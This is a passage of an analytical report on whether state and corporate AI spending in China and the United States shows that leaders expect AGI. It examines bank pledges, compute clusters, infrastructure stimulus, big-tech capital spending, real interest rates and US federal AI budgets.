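Leaders who expected AGI in the 2040s would mostly act as the middle column describes, because investing in chips and skilled engineers would be a sensible way to prepare. The test can therefore provide evidence against a belief in imminent AGI, but little evidence about a belief in distant AGI.

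### The Bank of China's trillion yuan

The Bank of China, one of the country's largest state banks, launched its AI plan at an event with every major economic ministry present. Zhipu's chief executive was a co-chair. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, called large models "a strategic pillar for ensuring national security". The believer in ChinaTalk's debate took this as proof of commitment.

The eligible sectors include chips, data and algorithms, as well as AI combined with robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and the "low-altitude economy" (drones and flying taxis). A leader in a hurry to reach AGI would have no reason to include flying taxis, but an industrial planner would include all of these sectors to make existing and new industries more productive.

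Most of the bank's financing methods also suit industrial planning better than a bet on AGI. It can offer loans, bonds, equity, leasing or insurance, and ForkLog's *China Allocates $137.5 Billion for AI Race* mentions property insurance for the companies involved. Suppose a bank lends 100 yuan for a year at 3 percent interest and gets nothing back if the borrower fails. It breaks even only if the chance of repayment is at least 100/103, or about 97 percent. A laboratory with a 10 percent chance of building something worth a hundred times its cost would be a very good investment for a shareholder but a very bad one for this lender, who gets back at most 103 yuan.

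Bank of China says it has also bought equity stakes of over 100 million yuan each in Galbot, a robotics company, and Origin Quantum, a quantum computing company. Neither is a frontier AI laboratory, and the stakes, at about $15 million each, are tiny compared with the bank's trillion-yuan pledge.

The evidence from location is more evenly balanced. Ge named computing centers in China's eight national hubs as a priority, and ChinaTalk's believer argued that this would centralize computing power. But the hubs were part of the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, which began before ChatGPT was released, and eight regions are much less centralized than one large site. The bank has also spread its promises widely. GMT8 Press' *The Bank of China announced the "Action Plan to Support the Development* (2025) reports that the bank's branch in Guangxi, a southern region bordering Vietnam, offered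 the local AI industry 30 billion yuan over five years. If branches in all 31 of the mainland's provincial-level regions offered as much, the total would be 930 billion yuan. The bank hasn't said that it reached a trillion this way, but ordinary regional lending could account for most of that sum.

The sum is also fairly ordinary for this bank. In *Empowering Innovation through Technology Finance*, the Bank of China reports 4.59 trillion yuan in outstanding technology loans. Even if the whole AI pledge consisted of new loans and none were repaid for five years, that total would grow by only 22 percent. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, notes that some Chinese banks aim to increase their loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent.

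In May 2026 the bank made a very similar pledge to biomedicine, promising at least 1 trillion yuan for 2026–30 (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Bank of China unveils 1 trillion yuan biomedicine support plan in Shanghai*, 2026). Few would read this as evidence that Chinese bankers expect a drug as consequential as AGI. If the bank offers a trillion yuan to any industry that the plan favors, its AI pledge is about as likely whether or not the leadership expects AGI. The likelihood ratio is then close to one, and the pledge should hardly change an analyst's estimate of whether the leadership expects AGI.

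### The industry ministry's "AGI" round

Apart from its title and timing, little about the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's funding round suggests that officials believed in AGI. The title lists 通用人工智能 (AGI or general-purpose AI) among the round's subjects, and the round followed the Politburo's first use of the term in April 2023.

The ministry published a list of tasks, and companies and institutes competed to carry them out. This spreads the work among many applicants. The ministry listed AGI beside the metaverse, which suggests that officials saw AGI as one more "future industry" in which China should have an early presence.

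The size of the clusters is better evidence of the ministry's aims. A cluster of 1,024 Nvidia A100s, running at 35 percent of its theoretical speed, could have repeated the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in about a month. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 67 times as much computation by Epoch AI's estimates, so the same cluster would have needed nearly six years to train it. If the ministry had wanted China to overtake OpenAI by 2025, it would have asked for a cluster that could at least train a model like GPT-4 by then.

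The hardware would also have been cheap. A server with eight H200s sold for about $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025, so 1,024 chips would cost around $38 million. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why officials didn't ask for more. Export controls might, because good chips were already scarce in 2023 and the ministry may have asked for what it thought applicants could get.

Officials might also have believed that AGI would come from new ideas instead of large clusters, in which case funding many small experiments would be reasonable. This is hard to rule out, but older programs that weren't aimed at AGI also spread their money across small projects, and Chinese ministries seem to fund research this way whatever the subject. ChinaTalk's skeptic mentions an earlier national AI "megaproject" that split only $300 million among dozens of small research projects.

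The figure of 1,024 is now badly out of date as a measure of official ambition. *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the same ministry and two other agencies issued a roadmap calling for clusters of more than 10,000 processors. An analyst who relied on the 2023 round would therefore underestimate how much computing power officials now want. But it would also be easy to mistake the new target for a large increase, because Cnyes' *25兆元人民幣規模 中國啟動「六張網」超級基建* (2026) reports that China had already built 42 clusters of that size.

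### Signs of stimulus

The data-center plan is part of the "Six Networks" program, which also covers water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. Officials openly present the program as stimulus. Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) puts investment in the networks and related areas at over 7 trillion yuan in 2026. An NDRC official said the government would pay out most of the year's 755 billion yuan in central budget investment and 1 trillion yuan in special bonds by the end of June. Jiang said in July that the agency wanted projects to turn into physical work as soon as possible. This urgency would be consistent with concern about the year's growth figures.

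Computing is a modest part of the program. Cnyes gives a total of 20 to 25 trillion yuan for the Six Networks over five years, of which about 2 trillion, or 8 to 10 percent, is for computing. Gas, water, drainage and heating pipes are due to get about 5 trillion. Jiang's figure for computing is higher than Cnyes's but still less than the amount for pipes.

Spending on computing also can't replace much of the lost investment in property. Annual investment in property development fell by about 6.5 trillion yuan, from about 14.8 trillion in 2021 to about 8.3 trillion in 2025. Four trillion yuan over five years is 0.8 trillion a year, about an eighth of that drop. Stimulus helps explain why the package includes both data centers and drains, but a government that cared only about growth would probably have chosen something that employs more people.

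Other details don't fit stimulus very well. Jiang warned against a rush to build the computing network, and the planning agency had already made it harder for local governments to start small projects. Officials who only wanted spending would have let the small projects go ahead. The rule that 80 percent of the technology must be Chinese is consistent with stimulus as well as industrial policy, because buying an Nvidia processor creates work mainly in Taiwan and the United States.

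The data centers' locations suggest that Beijing also wants to use surplus wind and solar power. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026) compares the government's last two energy plans. The earlier plan listed data centers as infrastructure to build, while the new one treats computing as a source of electricity demand to be connected directly to wind and solar farms. Ma finds the largest clusters in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where grid operators waste a lot of wind and solar power because they have nowhere to send it. Ma thinks Beijing also wants to use more of China's solar equipment at home, since foreign governments increasingly resent Chinese exports.

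This explains well why planners like those regions, but the sites companies choose are weaker evidence of what officials want than Ma suggests, because anyone building a gigawatt data center would look for cheap electricity. The wording of the energy plans is better evidence.

The ten-year bonds are a further small clue, because a chip that loses 30 percent of its value each year is nearly worthless long before they come due. Officials who finance computing this way seem to think of it as they think of railways and power lines. CCTV Finance's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！* (2026) likens the computing network to high-speed rail and calls it a national grid for computing power. But the government uses long bonds for most large projects, so the choice may only reflect habit.

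### Whether AI gets unusual treatment

If China supports every strategic industry on this scale, its support for AI isn't evidence of any special belief about AI.

The best comparison is with the government's plans before ChatGPT. In May 2022, six months before its release, an NDRC official expected investment in big data centers and related fields to exceed 3 trillion yuan between 2021 and 2025, according to China Daily's *China plans major hike in big data investment* (2022). The NDRC's figure for 2026–30 is 4 trillion yuan. The two categories may not match exactly, but the increase is only about a third over a period in which AI went from a specialist interest to the main subject of technology policy. If the leadership came to expect AGI in those years, that expectation apparently didn't change the forecast much.

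A data-center plan of 400 billion yuan a year is small compared with what China spends on industrial policy as a whole. CSIS estimated in *Red Ink* (2022) that the state spent at least 1.73 percent of GDP on industrial policy in 2019. In a 2025 paper, IMF researchers put the cost at about 4 percent of GDP a year, counting cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap credit and cheap land. China's GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so the data-center plan comes to about 0.3 percent. Even if the state paid for all of it and never earned anything back, that would be about a sixth of the CSIS figure and less than a tenth of the IMF researchers' figure.

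Electric vehicles are harder to compare because the available figures measure different things. CSIS estimates that they received about $231 billion in support, such as rebates and tax exemptions, between 2009 and 2023, or roughly $15 billion a year. The data-center plan is about $59 billion a year, but that is the full cost of building data centers that customers will pay to use, so the larger figure isn't necessarily a sign of special treatment. If the state eventually lost a quarter of the money, the subsidy would be about $15 billion a year, the same as for electric vehicles.

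The Chinese state has also taken large risks on industries with no prospect of anything like AGI, such as solar power. In 2010 the China Development Bank offered solar manufacturers credit lines worth tens of billions of dollars. Suntech, one of the biggest borrowers, went bankrupt in 2013, but the government kept supporting the industry.

This evidence suggests that the state treats AI much as it has treated other top-tier industries. Triolo argues that AI has become more than that, because officials now use it to organize a broad transformation of the economy instead of listing it as one priority among many. He is probably right about the plan, but officials would do the same with a technology like electricity, so they needn't expect AGI to plan this way.

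### When industrial policy builds what AGI would need

The same spending can serve more than one of these three motives, which makes it weaker evidence that the state believes in AGI. For example, a chip factory built for self-reliance can make processors for a frontier laboratory. Haiqing Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes a state that provides energy, computing, chips and trained people, then lets companies compete to use them. RAND's 2025 study *Full Stack*, which Kyle Chan co-wrote, finds state support at every level from chips to applications and forecasts that it will speed up China's progress in AI. The leadership could pursue the policies in either account without believing in AGI. If DeepSeek or Z.ai develops AGI, it may use hardware that the state paid for to modernize factories.

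A government can therefore prepare for AGI at very little extra cost, and outsiders would see almost no difference in its budget. For this reason, the Bank of China's funding for flying taxis is weak evidence that China is unprepared for AGI.

Still, only part of the money buys things that an AGI program could use. Power lines and chip factories would be useful immediately, but loans to drone makers would not, nor would 42 separate clusters if a laboratory needed one very large one.

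The national supercomputing node in Zhengzhou is the best example of something that could serve either purpose. It has more than 60,000 Chinese AI processors, far more than the industry ministry asked for in 2023. CCTV Finance reports that customers use it for scientific computing as well as for training and running AI models, and that the wider network it belongs to queues their jobs. If leaders came to expect AGI soon, they could give one laboratory the whole machine for six months and make the other customers wait. This would require no new fund or data center and wouldn't appear in any budget, though the other customers would notice.

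## Company capital spending compared with state budgets

Amazon expects its capital spending to reach about $220 billion in 2026. That is three-quarters of what the Chinese state's draft data-center plan would cost over five years. In both the United States and China, companies pay for most AI computing, so an analyst who treats total national spending as evidence of a government's beliefs is relying mostly on decisions the government didn't make.

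### What the companies spend

The table gives what each company reports as capex. It converts yuan at 6.70 to the dollar, the rate in Alibaba's September accounts.

| Company | July–September 2026 | All of 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | Mostly cloud, but also the retail business; only the quarterly figure includes finance leases |
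| Alphabet (Google) | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | Nearly all servers, networks and data centers |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion | About $170 billion | Quarter calculated from the four-company total |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | May omit its 20 percent share of two jointly owned projects |
| Tencent | $12.1 billion | About $37 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third | Excludes advance payments for computing |
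| Alibaba | $7.5 billion | No calendar-year forecast; $17.6 billion from April to September | Whole company |
| ByteDance | Not published | Up to $70 billion in one press report, which gives no year | Unknown |

Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the four American companies' combined capital spending forecast at $720–740 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range, so the $650 billion that Brookings cited is out of date.

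Tencent's spending has risen fastest. It spent 84.7 billion yuan in the first half of the year and 81.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with about 79 billion in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* reports that Tencent expects capital spending to stay near this peak through 2027 and fall in 2028.

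Tencent's capex also leaves out a lot of what it pays for computing. Its free cash flow in the third quarter was negative 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been positive 16.9 billion without its advance payments for computing, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). Those payments therefore came to 86 billion yuan, more than its capex for the quarter.

Alibaba's capital spending varies from quarter to quarter. Alibaba (2026) reported 67.7 billion yuan for April to June, 75 percent more than a year earlier. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* gives 50.5 billion for the following quarter. The company had already warned that its procurement cycles fluctuate, so the drop does not necessarily mean it was losing interest in AI.

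The ByteDance figure is the least reliable. A column on the South Korean news site OhmyNews reports, without naming a source, that the company arranged a $29.6 billion loan to help it raise capital spending to as much as $70 billion. The columnist's figure for Tencent's second quarter is correct, but ByteDance publishes no accounts to check its figures against.

### One-eighth or one-quarter

In November 2026 a research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, compared AI spending in China and the United States. The team expected capex by China's large technology companies to be about one-eighth of the US level this year, and China's total AI spending to be about one-quarter ($220 billion against $840 billion), according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*.

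The Chinese total consists of $160 billion in capex and $60 billion in model training and inference. If the capex of China's largest technology companies is one-eighth of $730 billion, the middle of the American companies' forecasts, it would be about $91 billion. The other $69 billion of Chinese capex must then come from elsewhere, presumably from state telecom firms, data-center operators and smaller businesses.

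The American total exceeds the big four's capex by only about $110 billion. If all of that is capex by other American companies, including everyone's capex raises China's share from 12.5 percent to 19 percent (160/840). Adding the $60 billion for training and inference raises it to 26 percent. Each addition accounts for about half of the increase from one-eighth to roughly one-quarter.

The first addition seems sound. The research firm Rhodium Group separately estimated China's 2026 AI infrastructure spending at 932 billion yuan, or 15 to 20 percent of the American level, according to World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國*.

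The second is more doubtful. The Korea Times gives no breakdown of the American total, which may leave out what American companies spend on training and inference, although the team counted this spending for China. If so, and if American companies spend as much on training and inference, relative to their capex, as Chinese companies do, the American total would be about $1.16 trillion and China's share would fall back to 19 percent. The team may also have counted some machines twice, because when a start-up rents servers from Alibaba, its rent helps pay for equipment already in Alibaba's capex.

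The team was still right to look beyond capex, as Tencent's advance payments show. Other measures give still lower shares:

| Measure | China | United States | China's level relative to the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion | About $280 billion | 4% |
| Large companies' capex, 2026 | About $91 billion (implied) | About $730 billion | 12.5% |
| AI infrastructure, 2026 | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 17% |
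| Total AI spending, 2026 | $220 billion | $840 billion | 26% |

The figures in the first row come from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg and match the 23-fold American lead that Cheng (2026), in *Report affirms China's AI rise*, attributes to Stanford's AI Index. Tencent's first nine months and Alibaba's two reported quarters already account for $42 billion of the implied $91 billion, which leaves too little for a ByteDance budget of $70 billion. The ByteDance figure may cover more than one year or include data centers abroad, or it may be wrong.

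China's total is about 1 percent of its GDP and the American total is nearly 3 percent, so China spends nearly two-fifths as much relative to the size of its economy. Depending on the measure, an analyst could honestly describe Chinese spending as anything from a twenty-fifth to two-fifths of American spending.

The broader measures make China look more committed to AI, but they are weaker evidence of beliefs about AGI. Capital spending by large companies reflects the expectations of a few executives, some of whom talk about AGI. The $60 billion includes the cost of answering users' requests today, which companies would have to pay even if they were sure AI would never improve.

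### Why companies spend

Capex can reveal little about a company's belief in AGI. Tencent (2025) reported capex of 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, 24 percent less than a year earlier. A year later the figure was more than six times as high. If capex tracked belief in AGI, Tencent's executives would have become less confident in AGI in 2025 and then much more confident over the following year.

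Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary* attributes Tencent's low spending to the availability of AI chips and says the company's strategy had not changed. Demand for cloud services was growing at the time, and Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* reports that chip supply was limiting growth on the mainland.

Capex can also rise because a company is paying more for the same servers, not because it has become more optimistic. Alibaba attributed part of its 75 percent increase to more expensive chip components, and Meta raised its forecast in April partly for the same reason.

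Cloud demand explains much of the American spending. By April, Google's cloud business had over $460 billion in contracted work still to deliver, nearly double the previous quarter's figure, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that its cloud revenue could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted mentions of superintelligence in the companies' quarterly updates and found none for Amazon or Google. Their executives may well expect AGI, but they didn't need that expectation to justify the spending.

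Meta is a better place to look for such a belief, because it has no cloud business to rent out spare capacity. City AM's *Big Tech results* connects its spending to Mark Zuckerberg's aim of "personal superintelligence for billions of people". Its ordinary return, b in the spending model, is probably lower than Amazon's, which leaves more of the spending for belief in AGI to explain. But Meta also uses AI to sell advertising, and Zuckerberg admitted in April that he had no "very precise plan" for developing each AI product. That admission is consistent with either expecting superintelligence or being afraid of missing whatever came next.

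Fear of falling behind is easier to see at Alibaba. According to NDTV Profit's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Slashes Profit*, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, dismissed talk of an AI bubble in November 2025, and the company was considering "aggressive" investment to keep up with demand and fierce competition. Eight months earlier, Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had warned that American companies were building too much. So even within one company, it isn't obvious whose belief the capital spending reflects.

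Easy finance could also explain a boom, since companies with plenty of cash or cheap credit can afford to gamble. This explanation was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that the four American companies' combined free cash flow fell by 70 percent in a year, to $62 billion, and that Moody's has warned that their plans could "threaten credit quality". Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7 percent in July after it raised its spending forecast, despite record profits. Executives who keep building under these conditions must expect large returns, but they could expect them from ordinary cloud customers.

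Analysts disagree about whether chips or money holds Chinese companies back. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* blames a lack of good chips. Caixin Global's *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) treats the gap as a difference in how China and America fund AI, and Dir.bg considers money a bigger problem than chips. The answer probably depends on the company and the date. Chips limited Tencent more than cash did in 2025, but the combined free cash flow of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan that year to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Dir.bg reports that Chinese companies' revenue from their own models covers less than 8 percent of this year's investment.

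### Chinese founders who talk about AGI

Wu is one of the few heads of large Chinese companies who talk openly about AGI, which he describes as a stage on the way to superintelligence. In September he announced a plan for more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, close to the 24 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis counts in all of China today. Alibaba has also kept up with its earlier promise to spend 380 billion yuan over three years. If those are its fiscal years, which end in March, it spent about 188 billion in just four of the first six quarters.

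On 19 November, however, Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower both the 20-gigawatt target and its capex, according to HK01. He expected computing to be scarcest in China in 2027 and 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. He also kept a target of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue from outside customers by the 2031 fiscal year. These are the concerns of someone running a cloud business, so his spending gives no separate support for what he says about AGI. The targets don't show that he is insincere, because a chief executive who was sure that superintelligence would soon make them irrelevant would probably still announce them to satisfy shareholders.

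The adjusted loss of the Alibaba division that contains its model laboratories comes closer to measuring a bet on better AI. It was 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter, compared with 3.2 billion a year earlier. The division spends about five times its revenue on products that may pay off later, whereas the servers Alibaba rents to customers earn money immediately. But the division also includes a shopping assistant and an office agent, and the accounts don't separate them from research.

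Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has been more consistent about AGI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which shows that Liang is devoted to building it. The transcript is somewhat better evidence of his beliefs than a public speech, because he wasn't talking to Beijing or to customers. But he may have wanted the investors' money, which would have given him a reason to sound ambitious.

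DeepSeek's low spending when it was small was poor evidence of what its founder, Liang Wenfeng, expected. He already called AGI his destination then, but for most of the company's history he had far less money than that aim would seem to require. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in private capital in 2025, according to World Journal. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion, including stock-market listings. That is about twenty times as much, but only about a third of Amazon's capital spending in a single quarter. DeepSeek is now preparing to list in Shanghai and building a data center of at least a gigawatt.

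A believer in AGI may also choose to spend little. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people think, but see themselves as "fast followers" who can build on the work of American labs. Some have allegedly trained their models on the outputs of American ones. If following is cheap, even someone certain of AGI would have a modest budget.

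### When private spending says something about the state

A company's spending is evidence about a government's beliefs only to the extent that the government changed that spending. If Tencent would have built the same data center under an indifferent government, the data center is not evidence of what Xi Jinping believes about AGI. A state can change a company's spending in five main ways.

| Channel | China | United States |
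|---|---|---|
| Permission | Central approval for large data centers and for importing Nvidia chips | Mostly local permits; federal licenses for chip exports |
| Subsidy | Cheap power, state-bank loans, stakes held by state funds | Mostly tax breaks |
| Procurement | State telecom firms and agencies build and rent computing | Federal agencies buy cloud services alongside much larger private customers |
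| Land and power | Planners steer projects toward national hubs | Utilities and state regulators decide who gets scarce grid connections |
| Direction | Officials have told companies which chips not to buy | Washington limits who may buy chips, but doesn't set companies' budgets |

Permission is weak evidence of a state's beliefs when the state gives up little by granting it. Officials who approved a campus in Ulanqab showed only that they had no strong objection to it. A refusal can be more informative. When Beijing refused the H200, it gave up computing power that its companies wanted. American federal officials mostly lack the power to approve or refuse a data center, so their failure to stop one is hardly evidence at all.

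Subsidies and procurement use the state's own money, so they are better evidence of official priorities than company spending is. They still need to be compared with state support for other industries, since China offers cheap loans to many of them. Likewise, a tax break that any American company can claim is no sign that Congress expects AGI.

A decision to supply data centers with power means different things in China and the United States. Cnyes cites an estimate by the bank Macquarie that the extra electricity China needs for AI by 2030 equals only 1 to 5 percent of the generation it added in the past five years. For the United States, the figure is 50 to 70 percent. The estimate is second-hand and such forecasts vary widely, but if it is roughly right, Chinese planners can supply data centers without denying power to anyone else. American officials who put data centers first would be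 asking other customers to wait or pay more, so they would have to value AI more highly.

State direction is the channel that reveals the most about the state and the least about the company. Wu expects Alibaba to train its models mainly on its own chips in 2027 and 2028. Washington has restricted the alternatives and Beijing has discouraged them, so this plan may not reflect confidence in Alibaba's engineers. Directing companies' chip purchases is also different from ordering them to build AGI. Beijing has told companies what not to buy, but it is not known to have told them to pool their computing for one giant model.

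The American government may still share its companies' hopes without directing the companies. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* describes American hopes for growth as tied to frontier AI, with the expected gains shaping regulation and support for the laboratories. It describes China as investing more narrowly and relying on competition to spread the benefits. The four companies' $730 billion doesn't prove these claims about policy.

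### Interest rates as evidence

Capital spending depends on chip supply, cash and competition, so some economists have looked for a market price that would show expectations more directly. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) in a January 2023 essay and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

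Their argument starts from a standard model of saving. In simplified form,

r = ρ + γg + h

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is expected growth, γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance of human extinction. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have less reason too. In both cases lenders demand a higher rate.

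If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1 and people expect 2 percent growth with no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. If AI led them to expect 10 percent growth, the rate would rise to 11 percent. If they still expected 2 percent growth but also a 5 percent yearly chance of extinction, it would be 8 percent. Long-term real rates in early 2023 were far below either level, and the three economists concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the next few decades.

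This method has the advantage of detecting both hopes and fears about AGI. Savers who expect a catastrophe push interest rates up, whereas a government that expects one may appear to doubt that AGI is coming.

The main objection is that bond traders may be wrong, or may never have thought about AGI. A trader who expects AGI can bet on rising rates, but could lose money for years while waiting for others to agree. The model also treats society as one saver. If most workers expect AGI to take their wages and enrich the owners of capital, they might save more, which would lower rates.

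Later evidence hasn't settled the matter. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) studied American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this would mean traders responded to better AI by expecting less growth or a lower risk of extinction. American long-term real rates were higher in 2025 than when the argument first appeared. A growing belief in AGI would raise them, but so would heavy government borrowing. Companies that borrow to build data centers also push rates up, whatever they expect from AGI.

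Interest rates are an even poorer guide to what Beijing believes about AGI. The formula applies to savers who can move their money freely, but China restricts flows of capital abroad, and its state-owned banks hold much of the government's debt. A low yield there may reflect the property slump or a shortage of safe places to put savings. Even in an open market, the yield would reflect the expectations of bondholders, which the Politburo might not share.

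## The United States government judged by the same evidence

The US government publishes itemized budgets, and its officials explain their decisions in hearings and interviews. An analyst can therefore infer the government's beliefs about AGI from its documents, spending and actions, as outsiders do with the Chinese government, and then compare the result with what the officials in charge said they believed.

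### From a "Manhattan Project" to "super intelligence"

The strongest American text on AGI comes from a commission that advises Congress on China. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The report calls for multiyear contracts for leading AI and cloud companies, and for the secretary of defense to give the project a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before almost all others. It proposes no budget for the program. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

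One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Critics objected that the full report, almost 800 pages long, contains no evidence for this and mentions AGI only when recommending the American program. The report also refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The commissioners received classified briefings too, so they may have had unpublished evidence that outsiders can't assess.

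The commission cannot spend money or direct an agency. A Chinese reader who treated its recommendation as American policy would make the same mistake as an American who treated a professor's essay in *Qiushi* as a Politburo decision.

Presidential documents have more authority but are vaguer about AGI. In January 2025 Trump made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the Federal Register (2025), and ordered officials to write an action plan. His order used the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, and so includes spam filters. The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, the main disputes at a House hearing on the plan included state AI laws, foreign regulation and federal use of Elon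 Musk's Grok chatbot. Congress would have had to deal with all of these even if nobody expected AGI.

Congress addressed AGI more directly in the defense policy act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI systems, including AGI. But the Pentagon can comply by holding meetings and writing a report, much as a Chinese ministry can comply with an instruction to "explore" paths to AGI.

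On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* attributes the change to worries about public opinion, citing a poll in which 73 percent of respondents said they would oppose a new data center in their community. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one unless Congress adopts a new definition. A count of the term in American documents would therefore show a large jump in October 2026, mostly because of the renaming.

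Days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's case for speed is one of the strongest any official has made. "Not being first increases the identified, and unidentified, risks, particularly from our adversaries," he said, according to India TV News' *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure US maintains lead in AI*. Trump called the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet, but he has repeatedly dismissed warnings about it as a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes the Force as a coordinator of agencies rather than a research laboratory. It has 120 days to write a report, and its leaders include the head of the federal personnel office.

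### What Congress has paid for

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, is the closest thing to the commission's program, at least in its rhetoric. In the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, he wrote of "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. But the mission, which the Energy Department leads, is meant to use AI to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear energy.

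| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department: AI in existing offices | $889 million | $769 million |
| Energy Department: new AI and quantum office | None | $1,200 million |
| Energy Department: whole Office of Science, including its AI work | $8.24 billion | $7.14 billion |
| National Science Foundation | $8.8 billion | $4.0 billion |

The first two rows come from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The department requested $1.97 billion for AI, more than double the previous year's figure, but the whole increase was for the new office, which would buy supercomputers. AI funding for existing offices would have fallen by 13 percent.

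Both chambers of Congress refused the $1.2 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, and a Senate draft allows at most about $468 million for Genesis. In late November 2026, the department was still running on the previous year's funding. Darío Gil, the mission's director, said, "We are limited by funding."

EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), a reprinted White House announcement, gives a larger figure. The total combines research awards, funding opportunities, data and facilities from more than 15 agencies. The announcement also covers 278 newly chosen research projects, which will get an average of about $1 million each if they share the $293 million that the Energy Department had offered. American analysts have cited similarly small, scattered Chinese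 grants as evidence that Beijing doesn't believe in AGI.

The department's entire AI request is about what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital in one day. It is also tiny compared with the Manhattan Project, the standard the commission chose. The Congressional Research Service has estimated that the project took about 0.4 percent of American output in its most expensive year, and the same share today would be over $120 billion. No program resembling the recommended one has received public funding.

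Defense spending is harder to trace. In 2025 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, but most of that was for drones. In June 2026 Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced AI faster and to build highly secure computing facilities, according to the Arabic newspaper *Asharq Al-Awsat*. Part of the cost may be in secret budgets. The Manhattan Project was kept secret from most of Congress, so an outsider can't completely rule out another one. But a modern version would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide.

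American companies are already trying to build AGI with their own money, so even a president who was certain it was coming might think that another billion federal dollars would hardly improve the country's chances. In the spending model, k would then be close to zero. A foreign analyst who concluded from these budgets that Washington doesn't expect AGI could therefore be wrong.

The proposed cuts to science are no easier to interpret. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes a former White House official who worries about cutting the National Science Foundation by 55 percent, because it funded decades of the research behind today's AI. But someone who expected AGI by 2029 might see little point in funding research that would take 15 years to become useful. Congress kept the foundation's budget at $8.8 billion for 2026 despite a similar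 proposed cut, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*, so the requests and the final budgets reflect different people's priorities.

### Export controls and the H200

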